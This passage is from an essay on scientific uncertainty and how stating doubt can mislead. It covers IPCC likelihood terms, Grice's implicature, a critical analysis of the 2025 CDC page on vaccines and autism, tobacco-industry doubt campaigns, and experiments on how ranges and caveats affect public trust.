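Climate scientists disagreed about whether they state less confidence than they hold. Lewandowsky published several supportive replies in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*. In one, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University wrote that people had attacked him for his public statements about climate science, and that he thought the attacks made him "water down" his words. This is a direct report from a scientist of saying less than he believes, although Lewandowsky chose which replies to publish.

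Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office commented on *Seeps and SCAMS Part III* (Sou, 2015), a blog post that attacked his criticisms. He said he could find no evidence that seepage had changed what scientists were doing, "just supposition". For example, nobody had traced where the words "pause" and "hiatus" first appeared. He had also pointed out that scientists were already studying short-term climate changes in the 1990s, before anyone talked about a pause.

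Lewandowsky replied by quoting papers that had presented the slowdown as a problem for climate science. One said that the lack of warming was "challenging the prevailing view" that human activity warms the climate. His co-author James Risbey added that climate scientists used to think it laughable to expect temperatures to rise in lockstep with carbon dioxide.

The following year, eleven climate scientists, including Santer and Michael Mann, published a paper on the "warming slowdown". Climate Etc.'s *Nature: Making sense of the early 2000’s warming slowdown* (2016) quotes one of them, Ed Hawkins, as saying that they were mainly answering claims, including one by Lewandowsky, that the period was not unusual. Hawkins also said climate scientists agreed that warming had not stopped. Santer and Mann had faced years of attacks from people who rejected their work. They might have absorbed some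 of their opponents' language without noticing, but they could also have thought the slowdown was real and worth explaining.

The quotations show that some scientists described a short-term change badly. But as Lewandowsky himself says, all these papers concluded that greenhouse gases were still warming the planet. Seepage may have made readers less sure of that conclusion, but there is little sign that the scientists stated less confidence in it than they held.

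### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC tries to prevent vague hedging by tying its likelihood terms to fixed probability ranges. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "more likely than not" above 50%. Matching terms cover improbable outcomes. Readers often take the terms to mean something weaker.

A separate confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Its ratings depend on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree about it, and have no fixed percentages. Ratings on the two scales can differ widely. For example, a person who understands coins well can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though she has no idea how the next toss will land.

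Fixed meanings still leave room for understatement, because each term covers a range. An author who is 99.9% sure can accept "very likely" without saying anything false. The authors also have to agree on a term. Suppose five of them are 92%, 97%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% sure. The strongest term they can all accept is "very likely", although four of the five would accept "extremely likely". Government representatives must then approve the summary line by line, which gives them another chance to ask for weaker wording.

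At the top of the scale, "virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.9999%, so readers can't tell a claim with a 1 in 100 chance of being false from one with a 1 in a million chance. The IPCC's guidance addresses this problem by letting authors state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming, as they eventually did for human influence on the climate.

| Report | What the IPCC said | Probability |
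|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate | None given |
| 2001 | Most of the warming of the past 50 years is likely due to greenhouse gases | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century is very likely due to human greenhouse gas emissions | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the main cause of that warming | At least 95% |
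| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The evidence improved over those 26 years, so "likely" may have been a fair description of what scientists knew in 2001. The claims in the earlier reports turned out to be right, but that alone doesn't show the reports were too timid.

The claim also changed. In 2013 the IPCC addressed whether people had caused most of the recent warming. In 2021 it used "unequivocal" for the weaker claim that people had caused some warming. Anyone who was 95% sure of the first claim in 2013 must have been at least that sure of the second. The 2021 report still gave a range for how much warming people had caused. Its best estimate was 1.07°C at the Earth's surface since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C.

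## When a true statement of doubt misleads

When the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", it left out a doubt that was too small to matter. A speaker might instead mention a tiny doubt without saying that it is tiny. This distortion by doubt may leave her listeners with a probability far from what the evidence supports, even if everything she says is literally true.

Misleading someone with a true statement of doubt differs from lying because the speaker says nothing false and may not intend to mislead. Whether the statement misleads depends partly on the audience. A worried parent who hears that studies "have not ruled out" an effect may take it as a warning, while a statistician learns almost nothing from it, since no study rules out every possible effect.

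### Why mentioning a doubt makes it seem larger

The philosopher Paul Grice explained the mechanism in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation assume the others are cooperating, which includes staying relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs. Listeners therefore infer things the words alone don't mean. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because otherwise the teacher would have praised his work.

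Raising a possibility can mislead in the same way. There are countless things that nobody has ruled out, so a speaker who picks one implies that it is worth mentioning. If an airline announced that its engineers had not ruled out a crack in the wing, most passengers would assume the engineers had a reason to suspect one, even if the statement only reflected the limits of inspection.

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 2% chance that a vaccine carries a serious risk. She assumes that a health agency would mention such a risk 90% of the time if it were real, and only 1% of the time if it weren't. When the agency mentions it, the likelihood ratio is 90, and her probability rises from 2% to about 65%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the agency would have mentioned the risk whether or not it was real, she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 2%.

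Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implication by adding a few words. "We haven't ruled it out, but the chance is less than one in a million" is as honest as the first half alone and much less alarming.

Since honest doubt and distortion often use the same words, we need other ways to tell them apart. There are three marks to look for:

1. The speaker demands a standard of proof that no study could meet.
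2. She applies the doubt to one side only.
3. She doesn't say how large an effect could remain.

None of these is conclusive. A journalist short of space may leave out the size of an effect without meaning to frighten anyone. But a statement with all three is very likely to mislead.

### The CDC page on autism and vaccines

The website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced that page. The new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism." Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

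The page's main argument is about scope, and it goes roughly like this:

1. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim about all vaccines.
2. The best studies concern one of them, the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.
3. American infants also receive seven other vaccines before their first birthday, and official reviews have found too little evidence to decide whether some of these cause autism.
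4. The general claim therefore goes beyond the evidence, and federal law requires agencies to publish accurate information.

In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed whether vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough cause autism. It called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship". Two later government reviews, in 2014 and 2021, reached the same conclusion, and the 2021 review found no new studies. Researchers have not tested each infant vaccine separately for a link to autism as thoroughly as they have tested MMR.

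But "inadequate" describes the studies, not the probability of a link. The same 2012 report considered 158 pairings of a vaccine with a possible harm and rated the evidence inadequate for 135, usually because there were few good studies of that exact pairing. For MMR and autism, it found that the evidence favoured rejecting a link. A reader could accept both verdicts and still think a link between the whooping cough vaccine and autism very improbable, because direct studies are not the only evidence.

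Much of the other evidence comes from tests of specific explanations. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* recounts that people first suspected MMR, then the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, then the aluminium salts added to strengthen the immune response, and then the number of vaccines. Studies of thimerosal and aluminium involved several of the infant vaccines on the CDC's list. None of these suspicions held up. A new suspicion about one of the same vaccines therefore starts from a low probability, even if nobody has studied that vaccine on its own.

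### The three marks on the page

The phrase "have not ruled out" sets a standard that no study could meet. On its page, the CDC objects that the MMR studies are observational and "cannot prove causation". Researchers could in principle run a randomised trial, but doctors consider it unethical to withhold a vaccine that protects children from dangerous diseases. Even a perfect trial could only limit how large the effect might be. If 3% of children are diagnosed with autism, a trial would need well over a million children to measure the vaccine's effect to within 2% of that rate either way. Measuring it to within 0.2% would take a hundred times as many, and would still not rule out an effect of 0.1%.

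Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told NPR for *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) that the agency might as well warn about chicken nuggets, "because you can't prove that either." The comparison is a little unfair. There was more reason to investigate vaccines, which act on the immune system and which about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe played a part. But researchers did investigate them, and saying that a link is "not ruled out" would be just as true after another hundred studies.

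The page also applies its doubt selectively. It discounts large studies of individual children because they are observational, but relies on a 2014 paper that merely compared the rise in autism diagnoses with the rise in aluminium from vaccines. That is much weaker observational evidence, since many other things have increased since the 1980s. The page complains that health authorities have "ignored" studies supporting a link, though it describes official reviewers examining two such studies and finding them insufficient.

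The page's use of a large Danish study of aluminium is another example. The study's main results showed no increase in any condition, but the page reports a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. This result comes from a supplementary figure based on a small number of cases. The journal's editor pointed out that the secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 27 of them would be expected to reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, and about half of those would point towards harm.

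The CDC page also omits how large an effect could remain. Anders Hviid, who worked on the Danish study, included this when he expressed a real doubt. He told ContagionLive for *Danish Study Finds No Increased Risk From Aluminum Containing Childhood Vaccines* that "very small effects, especially for rare conditions, cannot be completely excluded." His listeners learn that an effect is still possible but must be small.

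Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, defended the page to FactCheck.org as a "common-sense update" that reflected transparency and "ongoing scientific inquiry". Transparency would have been a fair reason to correct the scope of the old statement. The agency could have written that the evidence is strongest for MMR and less direct for some infant vaccines, and stated how large a risk the evidence has not ruled out in each case.

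### What the Danish studies leave possible

We can work that out for MMR from published figures. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. Doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of them, about 1%. The study reported a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjustment for age, sex, other vaccines and known risk factors, the ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

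The top of the interval allows for a rate 2% higher among vaccinated children, which would mean about 2 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children in Denmark. The table shows roughly how surprising the result would have been if MMR did raise the rate of autism.

| Assumed increase in autism from MMR | Extra diagnoses per 10,000 Danish children | Chance of a ratio of 0.93 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | about 1 in 40 |
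| 5% | 5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 10 | roughly 1 in 6,000 |
| 20% | 20 | less than 1 in 10 million |

The figures in the last column allow only for chance. The vaccinated and unvaccinated groups could also have differed in ways that hid a small risk. For example, parents who already have an autistic child may be less likely to vaccinate the next one, who is also more likely to be autistic. That would raise the autism rate among unvaccinated children and make the vaccine look safer than it is. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for this and also found no increased risk among children with autistic siblings.

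A risk confined to a very small group would be harder to find. If MMR doubled the risk of autism for one child in a hundred and didn't affect the others, the overall rate would rise by only about 1%, well inside the interval. According to the CDC page, the MMR studies "fail to account for potential vulnerable subgroups", but the 2019 study tested several of the most likely ones. It can't rule out a risk in a group that nobody has thought to look for.

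Even so, an effect small enough for these studies to miss couldn't explain what first made people suspicious. The CDC page cites the rise in autism since the 1980s. In CDC surveys, the share of American eight-year-olds with a diagnosis rose nearly fivefold, from 1 in 150 in 2000 to 1 in 31 in 2022. A vaccine that raised the rate by 2%, or even 20%, would account for hardly any of that increase.

*Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson et al., 2025) fills part of the gap for infant vaccines. It used records of about 1.2 million Danish children who had received different amounts of aluminium from vaccines by the age of two. For neurodevelopmental disorders as a group, which includes autism, the hazard ratio for each extra milligram was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97).

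The whole interval is below 1, which taken literally would mean that aluminium protects children. Hardly anyone believes that. More likely, children who received more aluminium differed from the others in some way that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. If so, the true uncertainty is wider than the interval, and the study could have missed a small harmful effect. Andersson and colleagues claimed only that, for most of the 50 conditions they studied, the data were incompatible with increases of more than 10% or 30%. American infants also receive more aluminium than most Danish ones, so applying the result to them requires some extrapolation.

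These results leave different amounts of doubt for different vaccines. For MMR, an increase of more than a few percent is very unlikely. For aluminium, a large effect is very unlikely, but the limit on its size is less exact. For infant vaccines without aluminium, such as those against polio and rotavirus, there is less direct evidence, so confidence relies more on the failure of every other suspicion. A public website could explain these differences in one paragraph.

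### Changes to the page in 2026

The 2025 rewrite kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who had voted for Kennedy's appointment after getting assurances about the website. In July 2026 Cassidy's committee was considering Erica Schwartz as the next head of the CDC. At her hearing, according to ABC News' *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026), she accepted that there was "overwhelming evidence" that vaccines don't cause autism, but she did not commit to removing the page.

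The following week the health department changed the footnote, and Cassidy announced his support for her. Owermohle's *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* reports that he called the edit a "sign of good faith". The new footnote reads: "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism." It adds that the department supports rigorous research and will update the page as reliable evidence appears. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) notes that the rest of the page stayed the same. A few days later, Cassidy said the page was still wrong and would frighten some parents out of vaccinating their children.

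The new footnote may be more misleading than the old one. The old one gave a political reason for the asterisk, and readers could judge it as such. The new one looks like a scientific reason, and attaching it to the words "Vaccines do not cause Autism" suggests that vaccines might be among the undiscovered causes. But scientists can rule out one cause without knowing all the others. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, also told Disability Scoop that it is "simply false" to say that scientists don't know what causes autism, since much of the cause is genetic.

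The edit also left in place a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine with autism in boys. Its publisher had retracted it in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws, according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. In early September the page still cited the study and contained the "not ruled out" sentence. By then President Trump had ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that more than a year of research under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link.

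### Tobacco and "no proof"

Tobacco companies misled the public for decades by emphasizing doubt. In January 1954, soon after researchers found that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer and there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to pay for more research.

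In 1954 this was not absurd. Several large studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers, but R. A. Fisher, the most famous statistician of the time, thought that a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene is entirely responsible, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had any evidence of such a gene. Fisher's explanation was still logically possible, but it required an enormous coincidence.

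The companies kept saying that nobody had proved the case, which became more misleading as the evidence grew. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a 1969 memo, writing that "Doubt is our product". He wanted to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The companies' own scientists had been telling them since the 1950s that the link looked real, so the companies expressed more doubt than they had. In 2006 a US federal court ruled that they had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

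The motives behind the CDC page may be different, since Kennedy appears to believe what he says about vaccines. Cigarette makers used "not proven" to make a large and well-supported risk look doubtful, while "not ruled out" on the CDC page makes a poorly supported risk look serious. Both phrases are true of nearly everything in science, so neither indicates how strong the evidence is.

### Balance in climate news

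Journalists can make well-established science seem doubtful even when they don't doubt it themselves. In *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. Only 6% presented the human contribution alone, and 6% mostly presented doubts about it.

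Each article could be accurate, since the people it quoted had said those things. But by the reasoning Grice described, readers would assume that reporters give two views equal space because both have serious support among scientists. A reader who knew nothing else might think the two views were about equally likely to be right.

How misleading this was depends on the date. In 1990 the IPCC said that the warming so far might be largely natural, so equal attention in 1989 fairly reflected a question that scientists hadn't settled. It was harder to defend by 2001, when the IPCC attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases. The 53% figure combines both periods, so it probably overstates how often balance misled readers.

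Newspapers have largely dropped the habit since. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) studied 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and judged that about 90% represented the human contribution to climate change accurately. Balance did have a reasonable purpose, since reporters can't easily judge a technical dispute and reporting both sides protects them from picking the wrong one. They can keep that protection without the distortion by telling readers how many of the relevant scientists take each side.

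### The order on "Gold Standard Science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including being reproducible, transparent, sceptical of its findings and "communicative of error and uncertainty". The order also requires agencies to acknowledge and document uncertainties in the science they use to make decisions, including how uncertainty builds up in their models.

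Defenders, such as the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, presented the order as a response to failed replications and falling public trust. They have a point, since new findings often fail to replicate. The order's main climate example is a scenario of very high emissions that agencies had treated as likely. Many climate scientists also think researchers relied on it too heavily.

Most critics accept the nine qualities and object to who will enforce them. The order lets agency heads assign a senior appointee to deal with violations, so a political official can decide that a scientist has understated the uncertainty and discipline her for it. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science and has campaigned for years for several of the same reforms, opposed the order on these grounds in a Guardian article with five other scientists. They feared officials would use the language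 of good science to reject findings they disliked.

Requiring scientists to communicate uncertainty needn't distort the evidence. The order also requires agencies to weigh evidence by its quality and relevance, and to avoid relying on highly unlikely assumptions unless the law requires it or they bear on the decision. Applied evenly, those rules would count against the CDC page, which gives more weight to a weak correlation than to large studies of individual children. But the health department defends the page by citing "gold standard science". It can do this when a rule requires scientists to disclose doubt but not to say how much doubt there is.

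### How much evidence is enough

A defender of the CDC page could say that the agency should demand extraordinary evidence before it reassures parents, because missing a real cause of autism would be a terrible mistake. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) made an argument of this kind in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

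The calculation is the one a scientist makes when she hedges to protect her reputation, except that the costs fall on other people. If L is the harm of accepting a false claim and M the harm of refusing a true one, she should accept the claim when its probability p satisfies

p > L / (L + M)

The threshold for accepting the claim is 50% if wrongly accepting it would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, and 99.9% if wrongly accepting it would do 999 times as much harm.

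Rudner's argument supports requiring high confidence that vaccines are safe, but it would require 100% confidence only if needless doubt did no harm. Such doubt will lead some parents to skip vaccines, and measles kills between 1 and 3 of every 1,000 children who catch it. Someone who applies Rudner's rule has to count those deaths as well.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave others to decide what to do. Jeffrey pointed out that people use the same hypothesis in many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold could suit them all. A parent, a vaccine manufacturer and a court may each need a different level of confidence in the same finding.

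Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% still accepts the claim that the probability is 99%, and must have decided that her evidence for it was good enough. He is right about published estimates, which depend on choices about data and methods. But a wrong choice usually matters less when reporting a probability. Reporting 99% instead of 99.5% misleads people only a little, while wrongly choosing between "safe" and "not shown to be safe" can mislead them badly.

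Jeffrey's approach is also a good remedy for misleading statements of doubt, because saying that a claim is "not ruled out" misleads by leaving out how probable the claim is. Scientists often can't give a defensible probability for a claim such as "MMR causes some cases of autism", but they can usually report the largest effect that fits the data.

### Whether scientists should be fully open

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that scientists shouldn't always be open. Many people misunderstand how good science works. They may expect scientists to agree about everything or to be free of ambition and rivalry. If scientists show them how research really happens, these people may conclude that it has gone wrong and reject findings that deserve their trust. In 2009, when someone published stolen emails between climate scientists,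 many readers took ordinary arguments and blunt remarks as signs of fraud. John concludes that when scientists talk to the public, getting people to believe well-supported claims matters more than openness or even honesty.

John explains why disclosing every doubt can leave people worse informed, but that doesn't make concealment safe. The CDC page alleges that health agencies used to say "vaccines do not cause autism" "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". People who suspect that officials choose words for their effect have less reason to believe a reassurance, even a true one. A health agency that followed John's advice would confirm this suspicion if it did so openly and would risk being found out if it did so secretly.

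An agency that leaves out a doubt because it is negligible can defend the omission in public by showing how small the doubt is. But leaving out a doubt because people might react badly to it works only as long as the public doesn't notice. In most cases, the agency can avoid the choice by mentioning the doubt and its size.

The opposite risk is that people will accuse critics of "distortion by doubt" to silence them. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann warn about this in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They examine several proposed ways to identify harmful dissent, such as checking whether dissenters act in bad faith, break the rules of good research or put others at unfair risk. They argue that none of these is reliable, because motives are hard to discover, industry money sometimes pays for sound research, and scientists disagree about the rules. A campaign against bad dissent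 could therefore frighten off the honest critics whom science depends on. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it would be better to make scientific institutions worthy of trust, and to admit that many disputes that appear to be about evidence are really about values.

The history of COVID-19 supports this warning. In the spring of 2020, researchers who said the virus was airborne were contradicting the World Health Organization, which had labelled it a fact that the virus was not. The researchers were right, but a rule against spreading doubt about official health advice would have counted against them.

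The three marks would not have ruled out those researchers' claim, because they pointed to specific evidence, such as the outbreak at the choir rehearsal, and experiments on the air in hospital rooms could have counted against it. Don Page's doubt about whether physics fully describes the brain also passes, although it concerns one of the best-tested theories in science. He thinks the effect is improbable and worked out how small it would have to be. The marks apply to what a person says, not to her motives, funding or qualifications, so anyone accused of distortion can answer by saying what evidence would change her mind and how large an effect she thinks is still possible.

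## How audiences respond to certainty and doubt

Critics of routine hedging expect "we could be wrong" to make the public doubt things they should believe. Its defenders expect people to trust a scientist who admits doubt, and to turn against one who sounded sure and later had to revise her claim. Researchers have tested these predictions in experiments, though mostly with claims that really were uncertain.

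People often confuse three outcomes of such experiments:

- belief in the claim
- trust in the speaker
- an accurate sense of how strong the evidence is

When a scientist admits that her study was small, her audience may believe the result somewhat less but still trust her, which is a good outcome if the result was shaky. An advertiser may gain both belief and trust for a false claim. To measure calibration, a study has to test whether the audience's impression is accurate, and few studies do.

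Most of the researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group if d is 0.5, but only about 54% if d is 0.1.

### Ranges and caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of expressing uncertainty about a figure. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

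The table combines the results of four such experiments with 4,249 people in all. Each number is the value of d relative to people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| Wording | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal caveat | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The caveat did much more damage than the range, although the range for unemployment extended only about 5% either side of the estimate. Readers who don't know how uncertain an estimate is may assume it is very uncertain, as Grice's account of conversation would predict.

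Single hedging words had no such effect. When the text said "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", readers thought the figure was no less certain than when it appeared without the hedge. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research on health messages, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) also describe several studies in which words such as "might" and "could" did not change trust. So the most common hedges may do little harm, but they may also fail to warn readers when a warning is needed.

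Van der Bles and her colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Some versions of the article said only that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did.

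*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a larger study. In the spring of 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, but the range had no clear effect on it. In a second experiment, 2,309 people in Britain read about daily deaths from the disease. The caveat again lowered trust in the figure (d = 0.25), but neither the caveat nor the range affected trust in the source.

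These results show that vague caveats make people believe a figure less, as the critics predicted. They also show that scientists have little reason to hide a range for fear of losing trust. But they don't support the hope that admitting doubt will win trust, because Kerr and colleagues found no case in which it did.

### Doubt with and without limits

In one experiment, people were more likely to have high trust in scientists when a prediction of sea level rise included a range. Lauren Howe and her colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the oceans would rise by about four feet in a century. Some also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. De Witte (2019), in *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*, reports that the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group than among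 those who read only the single figure.

Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". With this addition, the share with high trust fell to 4.9 points below the share among people who had read only the single figure. The result was the same for Democrats and Republicans and at every level of education.

The second statement gave people, if anything, a reason to expect more harm, yet it weakened the message. Someone who wants the public to take a danger seriously might therefore be tempted to leave out the possibility that it is worse than predicted.

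It isn't clear why a range raised trust in this experiment but not in those of Kerr and colleagues. People may expect a forecast for the next hundred years to be uncertain, and so find a single figure suspicious, but expect officials to know the number of recent deaths. Howe and her colleagues also measured the share of people with high trust rather than the average level of trust, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

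Telling people that doubt is normal doesn't reliably help. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people in Spain read about an imaginary flu outbreak and a vaccine for it. Expressions of uncertainty lowered trust in the health ministry, even when the message added that "in life, we never have perfect knowledge of any health risks". That statement is close to the general disclaimer scientists learn to make.

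Explaining how science works before presenting an uncertain message may do more good. In another study Gretton and Mastroianni discuss, some people first read that debate and uncertainty are part of science, while others read that science seeks absolute truth. Both groups then saw climate projections with ranges, and those who had read about debate were more willing to act to protect the environment. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because willingness to act is different from trust.

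### Confident messages and contrary news

The best argument for communicating uncertainty is about how people react when an estimate later turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, before most people knew how well any COVID-19 vaccine worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down the infection rate". The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

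Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but they fell more among people who had read the confident announcement (d = 0.34 for both measures). These people ended up with clearly less trust in the speaker than the other group. The final difference in willingness was smaller (d = 0.20) and could have been due to chance.

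The cautious speaker was wrong too, since 40% is outside her range of 50% to 70%. Admitting doubt seems to have protected her even though she hadn't admitted enough. But we can't tell which part of her message helped, because it combined a range, an explanation and several softer words. Participants also only imagined the week between the announcement and the bad news, so they had no time to forget what they had read.

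Gretton and Mastroianni cite other research in which early doubt made later bad news easier to accept. Some evidence also comes from people's own accounts. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt key information was missing, including uncertainties and harms. But people aren't always right about what changed their minds, and even more of this group, about 91%, complained that they couldn't understand what they heard.

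How far the experiment by Batteux and her colleagues supports hedging depends on how likely contrary news is. An early estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness will probably change, so a hedge is worth including to protect scientists from embarrassment. The conclusion that a virus causes COVID-19 is very unlikely to change, so it almost certainly doesn't need that protection. People may still hear about a stray study that seems to contradict an established conclusion, but the experiment didn't test that situation. It tested confidence that the evidence didn't justify, so we can learn little from it about how people respond to justified confidence.

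### Humble scientists

A scientist's behavior can also make her seem humble, whatever she says about a particular result. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of this with 2,034 people. In one, 317 people read about a fictional researcher who was developing treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said she "is not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was not afraid to assert what she knows. A neutral version included neither remark.

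On a seven-point scale, people rated her trustworthiness at 6.4 in the humble version, 6.2 in the neutral one and 5.6 in the arrogant one. Most of the difference came from arrogance lowering trust, and the gain from humility was small enough to be chance. In a similar study of 369 people, the humble version clearly raised trust over the neutral one, from 6.0 to 6.5, but did not clearly raise belief in the research.

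Those descriptions came from other people, and scientists have little control over how journalists describe them. In the last study, Koetke and colleagues presented 679 people with an interview in which the scientist herself spoke about the benefits of a break from social media. In one version she showed personal humility, for instance by sharing credit and being willing to change her mind. In another she described the limits of her methods, and in a third the limits of her results.

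None of these approaches clearly raised trust, perhaps because it was already above 6 out of 7. Personal humility barely changed belief in the research. But belief fell from 5.4 to 5.0 when she described the limits of her methods, and to 4.9 when she described the limits of her results, a drop of about half a standard deviation.

Koetke and colleagues say that these two approaches "backfired", which is true if the aim was to persuade people. But learning that a result may not apply to everyone is a good reason to believe it less, and this was a single finding in psychology, where many results fail to replicate. The drop in belief would be a mistake only if it was larger than the limitations justified, which the study could not measure.

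### Being told that scientists agree

If hedges make established science look doubtful, telling people that scientists agree might correct the impression. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. About a third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read an unrelated message.

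Before reading the message, 72% of people underestimated the agreement, and the average estimate was 12 points too low. The message corrected much of this error but had far less effect on people's beliefs about the climate itself.

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
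| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02, with weak evidence against any effect |

Earlier experiments, mostly in the United States, had produced similar results. The remaining third of the participants also read that 88% of the scientists surveyed call climate change a crisis, but this did not increase their worry or support for action.

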